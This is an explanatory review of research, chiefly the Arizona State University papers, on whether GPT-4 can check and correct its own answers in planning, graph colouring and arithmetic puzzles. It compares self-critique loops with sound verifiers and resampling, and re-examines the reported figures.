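# The Arizona State University studies of whether language models can check and correct their own solutions

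## The case for self-refinement in 2023

In 2023 and 2024, a group at Arizona State University released three papers on whether large language models can find and fix errors in their own answers. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested planning, and *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested graph colouring. Both appeared at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2023. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) added an arithmetic puzzle. It went online in February 2024 and appeared at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, in 2025.

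All three studies tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and found that it mostly could not check and correct its own solutions. GPT-4 is now several generations old. Research has since moved on to training, and *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports gains from teaching models to check themselves.

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time, predicting what is likely to come next from everything before it. Developers train it to do this on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, many papers already claimed that such models could reason, while others had begun to document failures in tasks from multiplication to simple planning. Subbarao Kambhampati's group documented some of these failures. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) reports that in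 early 2023 GPT-4 produced a correct plan for about 30% of problems from Blocks World, a standard test in which a planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern. An obvious remedy for so many wrong first answers is to have the model look at them again.

### The loop and its three jobs

Self-critique here means a loop in which a single model checks and corrects its own solutions. We can illustrate it with graph colouring. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). The task is to give each vertex one of a fixed number of colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

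A script first turns the graph into sentences ("Vertex 0 is connected to vertex 2") and sends them to the model, which replies with a colouring. The script then sends the graph and the proposed colouring to the same model in a separate query, to check whether the colouring is correct. If the model approves the colouring, the loop stops and that colouring is the output. If the model rejects it, the model must also list the edges that are wrong. The script then sends a feedback prompt containing this list, the earlier attempts, a statement that the last answer failed, and a request for a new colouring. In the colouring study, Stechly and colleagues stopped the loop after 15 rounds if the model had not approved a colouring, and used its last one.

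After its first guess, the model has to judge whether the answer is right, write a critique identifying what is wrong, and use that critique to produce a better answer. Stechly and colleagues later tested these three steps separately, which matters because a good overall score can hide a failure at any of them. A model might judge answers well but explain their errors badly. It might also write an accurate critique but not use it in the next attempt, which is then just a second guess.

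Judging matters most because the verdict determines when the loop stops. A false positive, where the verifier accepts a wrong answer, ends the loop too early. A false negative, where the verifier rejects a correct answer, sends the loop past a solution it already had, and the model may not find another. Standard prompting (ask once, take the first answer) cannot lose a correct answer in this way, so the loop improves on it only if it fixes more answers than it spoils.

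### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two methods from March 2023 did the most to popularize the loop. In Self-Refine, the simpler of the two, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, the model writes a draft, comments on it, and rewrites it using the comments, repeating this a few times. The method uses no further training and no outside program. The comments address the aims of the task; *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking how a text could be more positive.

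Madaan and colleagues tried this on seven tasks, including writing dialogue replies, reversing the sentiment of a review, speeding up code, making code more readable, and solving grade-school mathematics problems. They reported gains of 5 to 40 percentage points over direct output from the same models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and gains of up to 13 points on code with Codex, an OpenAI model for programming. Many of these large gains, however, are on tasks where "better" is a matter of preference, and for some of those tasks another language model scored the output, which Stechly and colleagues count against the evidence.

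GPT-4's accuracy on the maths problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, which is outside the headline range of gains. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to notice whether a solution contained an error, since ChatGPT commented that everything looked good on 94% of the solutions. The Arizona State group later made a similar argument. Stechly and colleagues quote, against Self-Refine, the general claim that a model "can often provide useful feedback and improve its own output accordingly". Given the maths result, that claim applies mainly to drafts that leave room for improvement, and only weakly to problems with a single right answer.

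Reflexion, which made the bolder claim, deals with agents, models that act in an environment over many steps and can try again after failing. After each failure the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the next attempt starts with the last few notes in the prompt. In one example the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It looked for the mug first, lost track of the lamp and failed. Its note recorded that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and the second attempt succeeded. Shinn and colleagues compare such a note to a "semantic" gradient signal. In ordinary training, a gradient shows how to adjust a model's parameters. The note guides the next attempt through the prompt, without changing the parameters.

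They concluded that notes of this kind are a great help to a model learning a complex task within "a handful of trials", and the numbers were good:

- On AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks like the one with the mug, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks, an improvement of 22 points over a strong baseline after 12 rounds of trials.
- On HotPotQA, questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, accuracy rose by 20 points.
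- On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, it solved 91% against GPT-4's 80%.

On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the method did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone, 77% against 80%.

The criterion for a failed attempt differed by task. On HotPotQA, the experiment compared each answer with the known correct one, which critics later objected to. In AlfWorld, a simple rule marked an attempt as failed if the agent had repeated an action fruitlessly or used more than 30 steps. For programming, the model wrote its own tests and the computer ran them.

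A small experiment in the Reflexion paper bears on the three jobs. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With both tests and written reflections, it solved 68%. With tests but no reflections it stayed at 60%, which is evidence that the written critique helped. With reflections but no tests it fell to 52%. Shinn and colleagues concluded that without tests the agent could not tell whether its current program was correct, and so kept making harmful edits. Each of these differences is only four programs, so their exact sizes mean little, but the drop without tests is some evidence against relying on the model to do all the judging itself.

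In another kind of self-checking, the model chooses among its answers without rewriting them. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, had a model hide a number in the question, work backwards from each candidate answer to recover it, and keep the candidate that let it do so most reliably. This raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 60.8% to 65.1%.

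### Why checking ought to be easier

The methods papers mostly justified self-refinement by comparing it to the way people revise their own work. Others argued more generally that "evaluation is easier than generation," as Jan Leike put it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, listed this as one of five reasons for optimism. The roboticist Eric Jang applied the same idea to GPT-4 checking its own output in *Can LLMs Critique and Iterate on Their Own Outputs?* (2023).

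The case for self-refinement starts from the fact that, for many problems, checking a proposed solution takes far less work than finding one. The graphs in the colouring study had between 10 and 17 vertices and 24 edges on average. With three colours, a graph of 17 vertices has 3^17 possible colourings, about 129 million. A program can check any one of them by comparing the colours at the two ends of each edge, which takes about two dozen comparisons. A good search algorithm does not try every colouring, but most computer scientists believe that, for graphs in general, the work of finding a valid one grows faster than any fixed power of the graph's size, while the work of checking grows in proportion to the number of edges.

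In complexity theory, P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check within such a bound. Colouring is "NP-complete", meaning that it is in NP and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The belief that no such method exists is equivalent to the belief that P and NP differ.

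The argument for self-refinement is that if checking a solution is easier than finding one, a model too weak to find an answer may still recognise a correct one. If so, it can keep guessing, reject the bad guesses, learn from each, and stop at a good one.

Leike supported the first step with everyday cases, such as the fact that comparing smartphones is easier than building one, but also noted exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encryption depends on a similar asymmetry. Leike also left open how much easier it is to evaluate code than to write it if you can't run it. The argument was about people using AI assistance to judge the work of AI systems, so it needs additional support before it applies to a model judging its own work.

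Jang tried to show with examples that language models critique better than they generate, which the argument for self-refinement requires. When asked for a poem that does not rhyme, GPT-4 wrote one that did. When asked whether the poem met the assignment, it apologised and wrote a better one. It also multiplied 53,467 by 76,935 incorrectly, and when asked whether the answer was correct, it answered no and gave another wrong product. It therefore seemed to recognise an error it could not fix. Jang came away "fairly convinced" of the claim, but called the examples anecdotal and asked for proper measurement.

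The multiplication example is weaker evidence than it seems that GPT-4 can recognize its own errors. Jang checked that the model kept its answers for numbers under 20, to rule out that the question itself was prompting it to retract them. But a model that rejects every answer to a long multiplication, right or wrong, and accepts every answer to a short one would also pass that check. Distinguishing error recognition from blanket rejection requires testing whether the model accepts correct answers to hard problems.

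### The approximate-retrieval objection

Kambhampati disputes the middle step. In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he wrote that the optimism rests on "analogies to humans or indirect nods to computational complexity arguments", and that neither carries over. Complexity theory measures how many steps an algorithm needs when it is guaranteed to get the right result, and a language model asked about a colouring need not be running any such algorithm. On his account, it does approximate retrieval, reconstructing a plausible continuation of the prompt word by word from patterns in its training text, rather than looking up an exact record as a database does. This lets it combine patterns into something new, but also means it cannot reliably reproduce even what it has seen.

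For a system of that kind, the difficulty of a task should depend little on the length of the shortest correct procedure and mainly on how closely the prompt resembles text the model has learned from. "Is this colouring valid?" is then one more prompt to complete, and the model may give a fluent verdict without checking each edge of the graph.

The group had some independent evidence for this view. Kambhampati reports that GPT-4's performance collapsed when they disguised the names of the actions and objects in planning problems but left the logic unchanged. Ordinary planning software had no trouble, because its algorithms don't depend on the names. This is decent evidence about how GPT-4 made plans, but only indirect evidence about how it would check them. The objection removes a reason to expect checking to succeed, but doesn't by itself show that checking must fail. The colouring paper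 also states the objection conditionally, saying that complexity should be irrelevant "to the extent" that models do approximate retrieval. A model that writes out the colours at both ends of every edge before giving a verdict is carrying out the checking algorithm, however it produces the words, and it might well benefit from the check being short.

According to Kambhampati, the question had also gone unsettled because many demonstrations of self-improvement used tasks such as essay writing, where no program can check whether a revision is correct. Without such a check, it is hard to tell whether a confident critic is a good one. The Arizona State studies therefore used planning, graph colouring and arithmetic, which have sound verifiers, meaning programs whose verdicts are guaranteed correct. Researchers can compare the model's verdicts with the program's and count the model's errors.

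The two views predict different results on such problems. If checking is easier than solving for GPT-4, as it is for an algorithm, GPT-4 should judge colourings much better than it produces them, and the loop should beat standard prompting. If reflection works like a gradient, a critique that names the faulty edge should also help more than just "wrong, try again". On the retrieval view, a short check is not easier for GPT-4. It should judge colourings about as unreliably as it produces them, with both false positives and false negatives, and the loop should reliably improve results only when a sound verifier decides when to stop.

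The two sides also disagree about future models, though this is harder to test. Shinn and colleagues expected their method to improve as models did, and their finding of no gain with a much weaker model is consistent with that. Kambhampati allowed that further training on planning problems might improve a model's guesses, but held that the model would then only be retrieving plans from memory, which would not show that it can plan. Higher scores alone could not refute that position, though measurements could refute the narrower claim that models are no better at checking answers than at producing them.

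## What the Arizona State experiments found

The group released the planning and colouring papers in October 2023. GPT-4 accepted too many of its own wrong plans, while in the colouring tests it rejected almost every correct answer it had produced. Self-critique still raised the planning score, but on colouring it did far worse than taking the first answer.

### Planning

In Blocks World, the model has to list the moves for a hand that holds one block at a time and can only lift a block with nothing on top of it. A plan fails if one of its moves is impossible at that point in the plan, or if the blocks end up in the wrong arrangement. VAL, a standard plan checker, detects both faults by following the moves one by one.

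Valmeekam and colleagues generated 100 random problems. For each one, they gave GPT-4 the rules, a solved example and the new problem, and it wrote a plan. GPT-4 then checked and revised its plan in the loop described earlier, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they ran the same loop with VAL as the verifier, a set-up from the group's earlier study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 problems with one attempt, 55 with self-critique and 88 with VAL.

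Self-critique therefore beat the single attempt by 15 problems, using about three and a half plans per problem. Valmeekam and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that self-critiquing "appears to diminish plan generation performance", which is true only by comparison with VAL. In the body of the paper they acknowledge the improvement and suggest that the extra attempts may have contributed to it, along with GPT-4's checking. But extra attempts can raise the score only if GPT-4 tends to approve the better plans or the later plans are better than the first ones, so some part of the loop is working.

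The paper's much-quoted false-positive rate of 84% is easy to misread because it covers only the last plan of each run. GPT-4 approved 92 of these 100 plans, but 38 of the 92 were invalid according to VAL. Seven more runs ended on a wrong plan that GPT-4 had correctly rejected, because the rounds had run out. GPT-4 had therefore approved 38 of the 45 wrong final plans, or 84%.

The loop stops as soon as GPT-4 approves a plan. If GPT-4 rejects a wrong plan, the loop usually moves on and that plan isn't counted, but any wrong plan it approves becomes the final plan and is counted. The sample therefore consists almost entirely of approved plans, which made a high approval rate for wrong plans almost inevitable. We can correct for this roughly. Runs averaged 3.48 plans, so GPT-4 must have rejected about 250 earlier ones. If all of those were wrong, it approved 38 of about 293 wrong plans, or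 13%.

In the third paper, Stechly and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 accepted wrong plans in a fixed set of 500, where the stopping rule has no effect. It accepted 64 of the 345 wrong plans, or 18.55%. GPT-4 did well on the easy cases, rejecting all 100 random plans and 98 of the 100 plans whose moves were all possible but led to the wrong arrangement. It did worse on plausible mistakes, accepting 30 of 100 plans that contained an impossible move and 17 of 45 wrong plans that it had written itself (38%). These breakdowns add up to 49 wrong plans accepted, not 64, and the paper's overall accuracy of 71.8% matches neither count, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the estimates range from 13% to 38%, which is poor for a verifier but far below 84%.

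Later researchers have read the higher figure as a general measure of the model's judgement. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) cites the planning paper as showing that models "missed nearly all of the true negatives", meaning that they accepted nearly all of the wrong plans. Its self-critique method raised the score of a later model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 49.8% to 89.3% on Blocks World.

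GPT-4's explanations were much worse than its verdicts. In the third paper's test, when a plan contained an impossible move, GPT-4 had to identify the first such move and the condition it violated. It rejected 70 of the 100 prepared plans of this kind but explained the fault correctly for only 8. Among its own plans, it rejected 25 of 40 but explained the fault correctly for none.

### Graph colouring

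In the colouring study, GPT-4 coloured 16 of 100 small graphs correctly at the first attempt, but only one when run in a loop with self-critique.

Stechly and colleagues traced the problem to the stopping decision. GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 runs but never recognised it as correct. In 39 of these runs, it claimed to see errors that were not there and moved on to another colouring. The loop's only success came in the remaining run, where the correct colouring came after the last round of feedback and so became the final answer by default. GPT-4 stopped the loop itself in only four runs, each time on a wrong colouring.

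In one example, the graph had 14 vertices and 17 edges and could be coloured with three colours. GPT-4's first colouring gave the same colour to three pairs of vertices that shared an edge: 9 and 11, 10 and 13, and 11 and 13. When GPT-4 critiqued this colouring, it identified 9 and 11, missed the other two pairs, and wrongly included 0 and 3, which share no edge.

The second colouring was very nearly right:

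| Colour | Vertices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 5, 6, 10 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 7, 11 |
| 3 | 8, 9, 12, 13 |

In the second colouring, only the edge between vertices 3 and 11 has the same colour at both ends. Vertex 3 has edges to 8, 11 and 12, none of which has colour 1, so giving vertex 3 colour 1 would have solved the problem. GPT-4's critique listed the pairs 2 and 3, 7 and 11, and 9 and 13, but not 3 and 11. The vertices in each listed pair have the same colour, but no edge joins them. The third colouring gave the first two pairs different colours, in line with the critique, and broke two constraints that the second had satisfied.

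GPT-4 correctly rejected all sixteen colourings in this run, though its reasons were often wrong. Because every colouring was wrong, the verdicts alone could not show whether it was checking the graph, so Stechly and colleagues needed to see how it judged correct colourings.

They gave GPT-4 five colourings of each graph: a correct one, a correct one with a single vertex changed to match a neighbour, one with too many colours, a random one, and one that GPT-4 had produced earlier. Of the 500 colourings, 118 were correct. GPT-4 accepted 30 colourings, and only five of those were correct. It accepted two of the 100 correct colourings that the researchers had prepared. Most often, as in the example, it picked two vertices of the same colour and claimed that an edge joined them. It invented edges in 256 of the 500 responses and misstated a vertex's colour in 107.

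GPT-4 rejected nearly all the colourings, right or wrong, which is the possibility that Eric Jang's multiplication example could not rule out. It accepted 4.2% of the correct colourings and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that a colouring was right. Its overall accuracy reached 72.4% only because most of the colourings were wrong, and rejecting all 500 would have scored 76.4%.

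Over-rejection doesn't fully explain the fall from 16 to 1. If GPT-4 rejects nearly everything, the loop outputs its last attempt, and the score should have stayed near 16 if last attempts were as good as first ones. The last attempts must have been much worse. Stechly and colleagues could not tell whether the false feedback made later answers worse, or whether later answers are naturally worse because the model's first answer is its most probable one.

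### The combined study

The third paper covered these two tasks and two more. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, using each number exactly once. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, one solution is 1 × 1 × 4 × 6. In one example, GPT-4 offered 6 ÷ (1 ÷ 4), which equals 24 but leaves out a 1. The 100 problems came from the harder part of a list ordered by how long people take to solve them.

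Mystery Blocks World has the same logic as Blocks World but disguises the names of the actions and relations. Instead of picking up and stacking blocks, the model has to "attack", "feast", "succumb" and "overcome", and a goal might be that object c "craves" object a.

Stechly and colleagues reported these scores and verifier errors. They obtained the two columns of scores by running each method on 100 problems per domain. They measured the error rates separately, on fixed sets of answers, most of which they constructed.

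| Domain | One attempt | Self-critique | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) |
| Blocks World | 40% | 55% | 18.55% (64 of 345) | 15.5% (24 of 155) |
| Mystery Blocks World | 4% | 0% | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) |

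The Blocks World scores and the counts of verifier errors on colouring match those in the 2023 papers, so these rows are not independent replications. The colouring score after self-critique is 2% here and 1% in the earlier paper, a negligible difference.

Each domain had only 100 problems, so most of the changes in score are weak evidence. Chance could easily produce a fall from 5 to 3, or even from 4 to 0. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, chance would produce a gap as large as the Blocks World gain roughly three to five times in a hundred, and one as large as the colouring fall about once in a thousand. The scores alone therefore show clear harm in colouring and a probable benefit in Blocks World. In the other two domains, GPT-4 solved so few problems at the first attempt that self-critique could not have lowered the scores much.

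The claims about these numbers changed between versions of the paper. The February 2024 version left out ordinary Blocks World, and in it Stechly and colleagues wrote that self-verification worsens performance "across all of our domains". The group had published the Blocks World gain four months earlier, but people who read only the 2024 version would not have known about it. The ICLR version restored the domain and changed "all" to "most". "Most" is accurate as a count of domains, but in two of the three where performance fell, the drop is small enough that it could be due to chance.

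The verifier errors rest on much larger samples than the scores. The most telling comparison is between the two versions of Blocks World, where GPT-4 accepted 78 of 100 prepared correct plans under the ordinary names and 3 of 100 under the misleading ones. A verifier that applied the stated rules would do equally well on both. This fits Kambhampati's retrieval view and, unlike the earlier finding about disguised names, directly concerns checking. It isn't conclusive, because strange names could also make a genuine step-by-step check harder, and the original planning prompts asked for the verdict before any reasoning, so the model couldn't write out such a check first.

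GPT-4 came closest to being a usable verifier on Game of 24, where its verdicts were right 87% of the time. Even there, it sometimes computed the right value and then rejected the answer. The prompt asked for the value of each expression and then for a verdict. On 1,000 correct expressions, GPT-4 computed 24 for 81.6% but called only 79.1% correct.

### Why 87% accuracy was not enough

On a task where the model's first answer is right 5% of the time, whether a verifier with 87% accuracy helps much depends on how its errors combine with the rarity of correct answers.

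Suppose the model answers the same question repeatedly until the verifier accepts an answer. Let p be the share of its answers that are right, t the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Out of all answers, a fraction pt are right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

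$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

This quantity is the verifier's precision. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also treats it as the limit that the final answer's accuracy approaches with unlimited resampling, and takes the verifier's benefit to be the precision minus p. It follows that the benefit is positive exactly when t is greater than f, so even a quite bad verifier helps if it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

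For Game of 24, p is 0.05, t is 0.793 and f is 0.104. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 would be right, and the verifier would accept about 40 of them. It would also accept about 99 of the 950 wrong answers, so only 40 of the 139 accepted answers, or 29%, would be right. The verifier makes far more mistakes on wrong answers than on right ones because there are so many more wrong answers.

For colouring, p is 0.16, t is 0.042 and f is 0.065, so the formula gives 11%, slightly worse than using no verifier. For Blocks World, p is 0.40, t is 0.845 and f is 0.1855, which gives 75%.

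Still, the formula's 29% would be nearly six times the single-attempt score on Game of 24, while the actual loop scored 3%. The loop also fell short of the formula on Blocks World. In the planning paper, 54 of the 92 plans that GPT-4 approved were valid, or 59%, compared with the formula's 75%.

Part of the gap on Game of 24 arises because the error rates were measured mostly on expressions that GPT-4 had not written. Stechly and colleagues constructed all but 100 of the 4,100 test expressions. GPT-4 judged between 79% and 95.5% of each constructed type correctly, but only 71% of its own expressions. According to the published counts, it rejected 213 correct answers in the whole test, and 209 of these came from the constructed set of correct expressions, so at most four were its own. At least 25 of its 29 mistakes on its own expressions were therefore wrong answers that it accepted. This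 means f is at least 0.25 for the answers the verifier checks in the loop, and the formula then gives 14% at best.

The formula also treats every problem as equally hard, but GPT-4 solves some problems fairly often and others almost never. On a problem it never solves, the loop can only end by accepting a wrong answer or running out of rounds, and each extra round is another chance to accept a wrong answer. An average over all problems does not show this effect.

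Finally, the formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the earlier ones, but the loop gives GPT-4 its earlier failures and its own comments on them. For one Game of 24 problem, with the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11, its feedback included (11 − 2) × 5 + 8 = 24 as the correct expression, although the left side equals 53.

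## Where the gains from repeated attempts come from

A model given 15 attempts can beat a model given one even if criticism doesn't improve its answers, because it needs only one correct answer and a reliable way to identify it. To measure how much the criticism adds, Stechly and colleagues replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of a sound verifier in each domain: VAL for plans, a short script for colourings and an algebra program for Game of 24. This prevented the loop from discarding a correct answer or stopping at a wrong one.

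### Criticism and fresh guesses compared

The group then varied the amount of detail in the feedback GPT-4 received about each failure. The least detailed feedback stated only that the answer was wrong. The next level added the first error, such as an edge with the same colour at both ends, or the first impossible move in a plan and the condition it violated. The most detailed feedback listed every error. All three versions of the prompt included GPT-4's earlier attempts. In the last test, resampling, GPT-4 received the original question again, without feedback or earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer or the guesses ran out.

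The scores are percentages of 100 problems:

| Domain | One attempt | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh guesses | 25 fresh guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | not tested | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocks World | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocks World | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

On graph colouring, the amount of feedback made no visible difference, and 15 fresh guesses did as well as any level of feedback. Even false criticism did no worse. In the colouring paper, Stechly and colleagues conclude that "blindfolded guessing does just as well as careful, crafted feedback". GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of its 100 self-critique runs, so those runs would also have scored 40% if a sound verifier had stopped each one at its first correct colouring.

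In the combined study they extend this to all the domains and write that the three levels of feedback show "very little difference". That is fair for three of the four rows but wrong for Blocks World, where GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when told only that its plan was wrong and 87% when also told the first error. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in ten thousand times. Extra guesses don't explain the 87% either, since GPT-4 solved only 72% with 25 of them.

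On Blocks World, accurate details about errors helped far more than a reliable verdict. The self-critique loop, with GPT-4 as its own judge, scored 55%. Replacing GPT-4's verdicts and comments with only VAL's verdict raised the score by five points, and adding a description of the first error raised it by another 27.

The 2023 planning paper has a similar but smaller gap. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems when told only whether its plan was correct, and 43 with either kind of more detailed feedback. Valmeekam and colleagues called the influence of feedback "minimal", and a gap of that size on 50 problems could easily be chance, but the later result makes it hard to dismiss the gap on either ground.

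One plausible reason for the exception is that errors in a plan are easier to repair. If VAL reports that a block had another block on top of it, the missing move is fairly obvious. In graph colouring, recolouring a vertex to fix one edge may create conflicts on three others. GPT-4 also has to understand VAL's feedback. In Mystery Blocks World, VAL supplied the same kind of information under misleading names, and GPT-4's score did not rise.

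Extra guesses help only if something can pick the right one. Stechly and colleagues also tried self-consistency, which takes the most common of 15 answers and uses no verifier. It scored 6% on Game of 24, 14% on colouring, 42% on Blocks World and 4% on Mystery Blocks World, almost exactly the same as a single attempt.

Resampling can also only help so much. If GPT-4 had a 16% chance of solving every colouring problem, at least one of 15 independent guesses would be right with probability 1 − 0.84^15, or about 93%. The actual figure was 40%, and ten more guesses added only four percentage points. The shortfall arises because some problems are harder than others, and a sound verifier can't select an answer that the model doesn't produce.

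Resampling does take less computation than feedback, because its prompts contain no earlier answers. With feedback, each prompt contains all the earlier attempts, so over 15 attempts the model has to process 105 old answers (0 + 1 + … + 14).

### The false-feedback test

The colouring study also tested whether GPT-4 judged criticism before acting on it. Stechly and colleagues told GPT-4 about a real error in some runs, and in others told it that a randomly chosen correct edge was wrong. They counted the criticism as followed if GPT-4 changed the edge so that its two ends had different colours. By that measure, GPT-4 followed 94% of the true criticisms (1,004 of 1,066) and 94% of the false ones (1,017 of 1,083).

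GPT-4 could have checked each criticism by comparing two colours in its previous answer, but apparently it did not. To critique itself, a model must be able to judge criticism as well as follow it, and these are separate abilities. A model that acts on every comment will fix real errors when the comments come from a sound verifier, but it will also change correct parts of its answer when it writes the comments itself.

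The 94% probably overstates how closely GPT-4 followed the feedback, because its colourings changed a great deal between rounds anyway. In the 14-vertex example from the previous section, GPT-4's third colouring changed the colour of at least one end of 16 of the 17 edges, although the critique had listed only three pairs of vertices. Stechly and colleagues do not report how often edges changed when the feedback did not mention them, so we can't tell how much of the 94% was a response to the criticism. Still, there is no evidence in these figures that GPT-4 treated true and false claims differently.

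### Newer tests on code and proofs

Two studies from 2026 made the same comparison with fresh guesses on other tasks and models. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small code-writing models up to eight retries on Python problems. The smallest main model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 74.9% of the problems with fresh guesses. It solved 68.8% when the prompt included its failed program, whether or not the test results were included too. Retrying with test results was therefore 6.1 percentage points worse than guessing afresh but 12.2 points better than a single attempt, so whether it appears to help depends on the baseline.

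Verma attributes the disadvantage of showing models their failed programs to anchoring, meaning that the models stay too close to their first attempt. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started fresh. The disadvantage was smaller for models whose first attempts were better, and at 7 billion parameters there was no statistically significant difference between the two methods.

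Li and Li (2026) ran a similar test in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* using Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs. They gave the model Qwen3.6-27B four attempts at each of 167 hard problems. It solved 45 when it started afresh each time and 18 when the prompt included an earlier failed proof. Adding Lean's error message for that proof raised the number to 40, while adding an error message from a different problem raised it to 26 or 27.

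The content of the feedback therefore mattered for Qwen, as it had for GPT-4 in Blocks World, but in Qwen's case it only offset the harm done by showing the failed proof. Most of the recovery came from proofs written in an outdated version of Lean's syntax, a problem the error messages made clear. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved 34 of 137 problems when it started afresh, 14 when the prompt included its failed proof, and 12 when the prompt included both the failed proof and the correct error message.

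Both studies support the Arizona State group's claim that fresh guesses help. The evidence is mixed on the group's stronger claim that the content of feedback hardly matters. Verma's results and the DeepSeek-Prover results fit that claim, but the Qwen results count against it. These findings may not apply to the strongest models of 2026, because all the models tested were fairly small and Li and Li switched off Qwen's extended reasoning.

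### Known answers and incomplete prompts

In October 2023, the same month as the first two Arizona State papers, Huang, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They examined earlier reports of success and found that Reflexion and a similar method called RCI had used the known correct answer to decide when to stop. The model revised an answer only if it was wrong, so revision could never lower the score, and every lucky second guess raised it.

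Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without using the known answer to decide when to stop. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the known answer. When GPT-4 had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, which they call intrinsic self-correction, its accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the set that Shinn and colleagues had used, its initial accuracy of 49% rose to 59% with the known answer and fell to 43% after two rounds without it.

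Part of the fall may come from the wording of the request. The prompts followed the RCI study, and a published example included an instruction to review the previous answer and "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo, a later version, with three wordings that were more neutral. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 91.5% to 90% or 91% after two rounds, a loss of one to three questions out of 200. These results are good evidence that self-correction didn't help, but a loss this small is only weak evidence that it did harm.

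They also argued that any method using several answers should be compared with a baseline that uses the same number. In multi-agent debate, copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine answers from GPT-3.5, debate scored 83.0% on school mathematics and a plain majority vote scored 88.2%. Voting worked here because GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time at the first attempt, so the correct answer was usually the most common one. It didn't work on the Arizona State puzzles because the correct answer to a hard puzzle is usually not the most common one.

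Huang and colleagues' criticism of Self-Refine concerns one of its seven tasks, writing a text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The initial prompt did not clearly require the model to use all of them, but the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. With these prompts, GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the concepts at first and 61.1% after self-correction. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the initial prompt asking for all the concepts, the first draft covered 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. The apparent gain from self-correction had come from making the full task clear only in the feedback prompt, though this doesn't account for Self-Refine's results on its other tasks.

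### The Tree of Thoughts dispute

The best-known result against the Arizona State position was on Game of 24. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 build a solution in three steps. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, it might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. GPT-4 then rated each partial solution as sure, maybe or impossible to bring to 24. The program kept the five best and asked GPT-4 for the next step. This method solved 74% of the problems, compared with 4% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The result seemed to show that GPT-4 could usefully evaluate its own work.

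Stechly and colleagues replied that Tree of Thoughts simply used a lot more computation. Each problem cost Yao and colleagues $0.74, as much as about 150 chain-of-thought answers. Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 make 150 plain guesses on each of the same 100 problems, used a sound verifier to pick the right one, and reached 70%. If anything, the comparison favored Tree of Thoughts, because the guesses contained no written reasoning and Yao and colleagues had paid only $0.13 for a hundred answers of that sort.

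But Yao and colleagues had already run a similar test and got a very different result. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 answers was right, and reached 33% with plain guesses and 49% with chain of thought. Stechly and colleagues passed 33% with only 25 guesses. The teams used different versions of GPT-4 and different prompts, which may explain the difference, but neither result establishes whether guessing matches the search in general.

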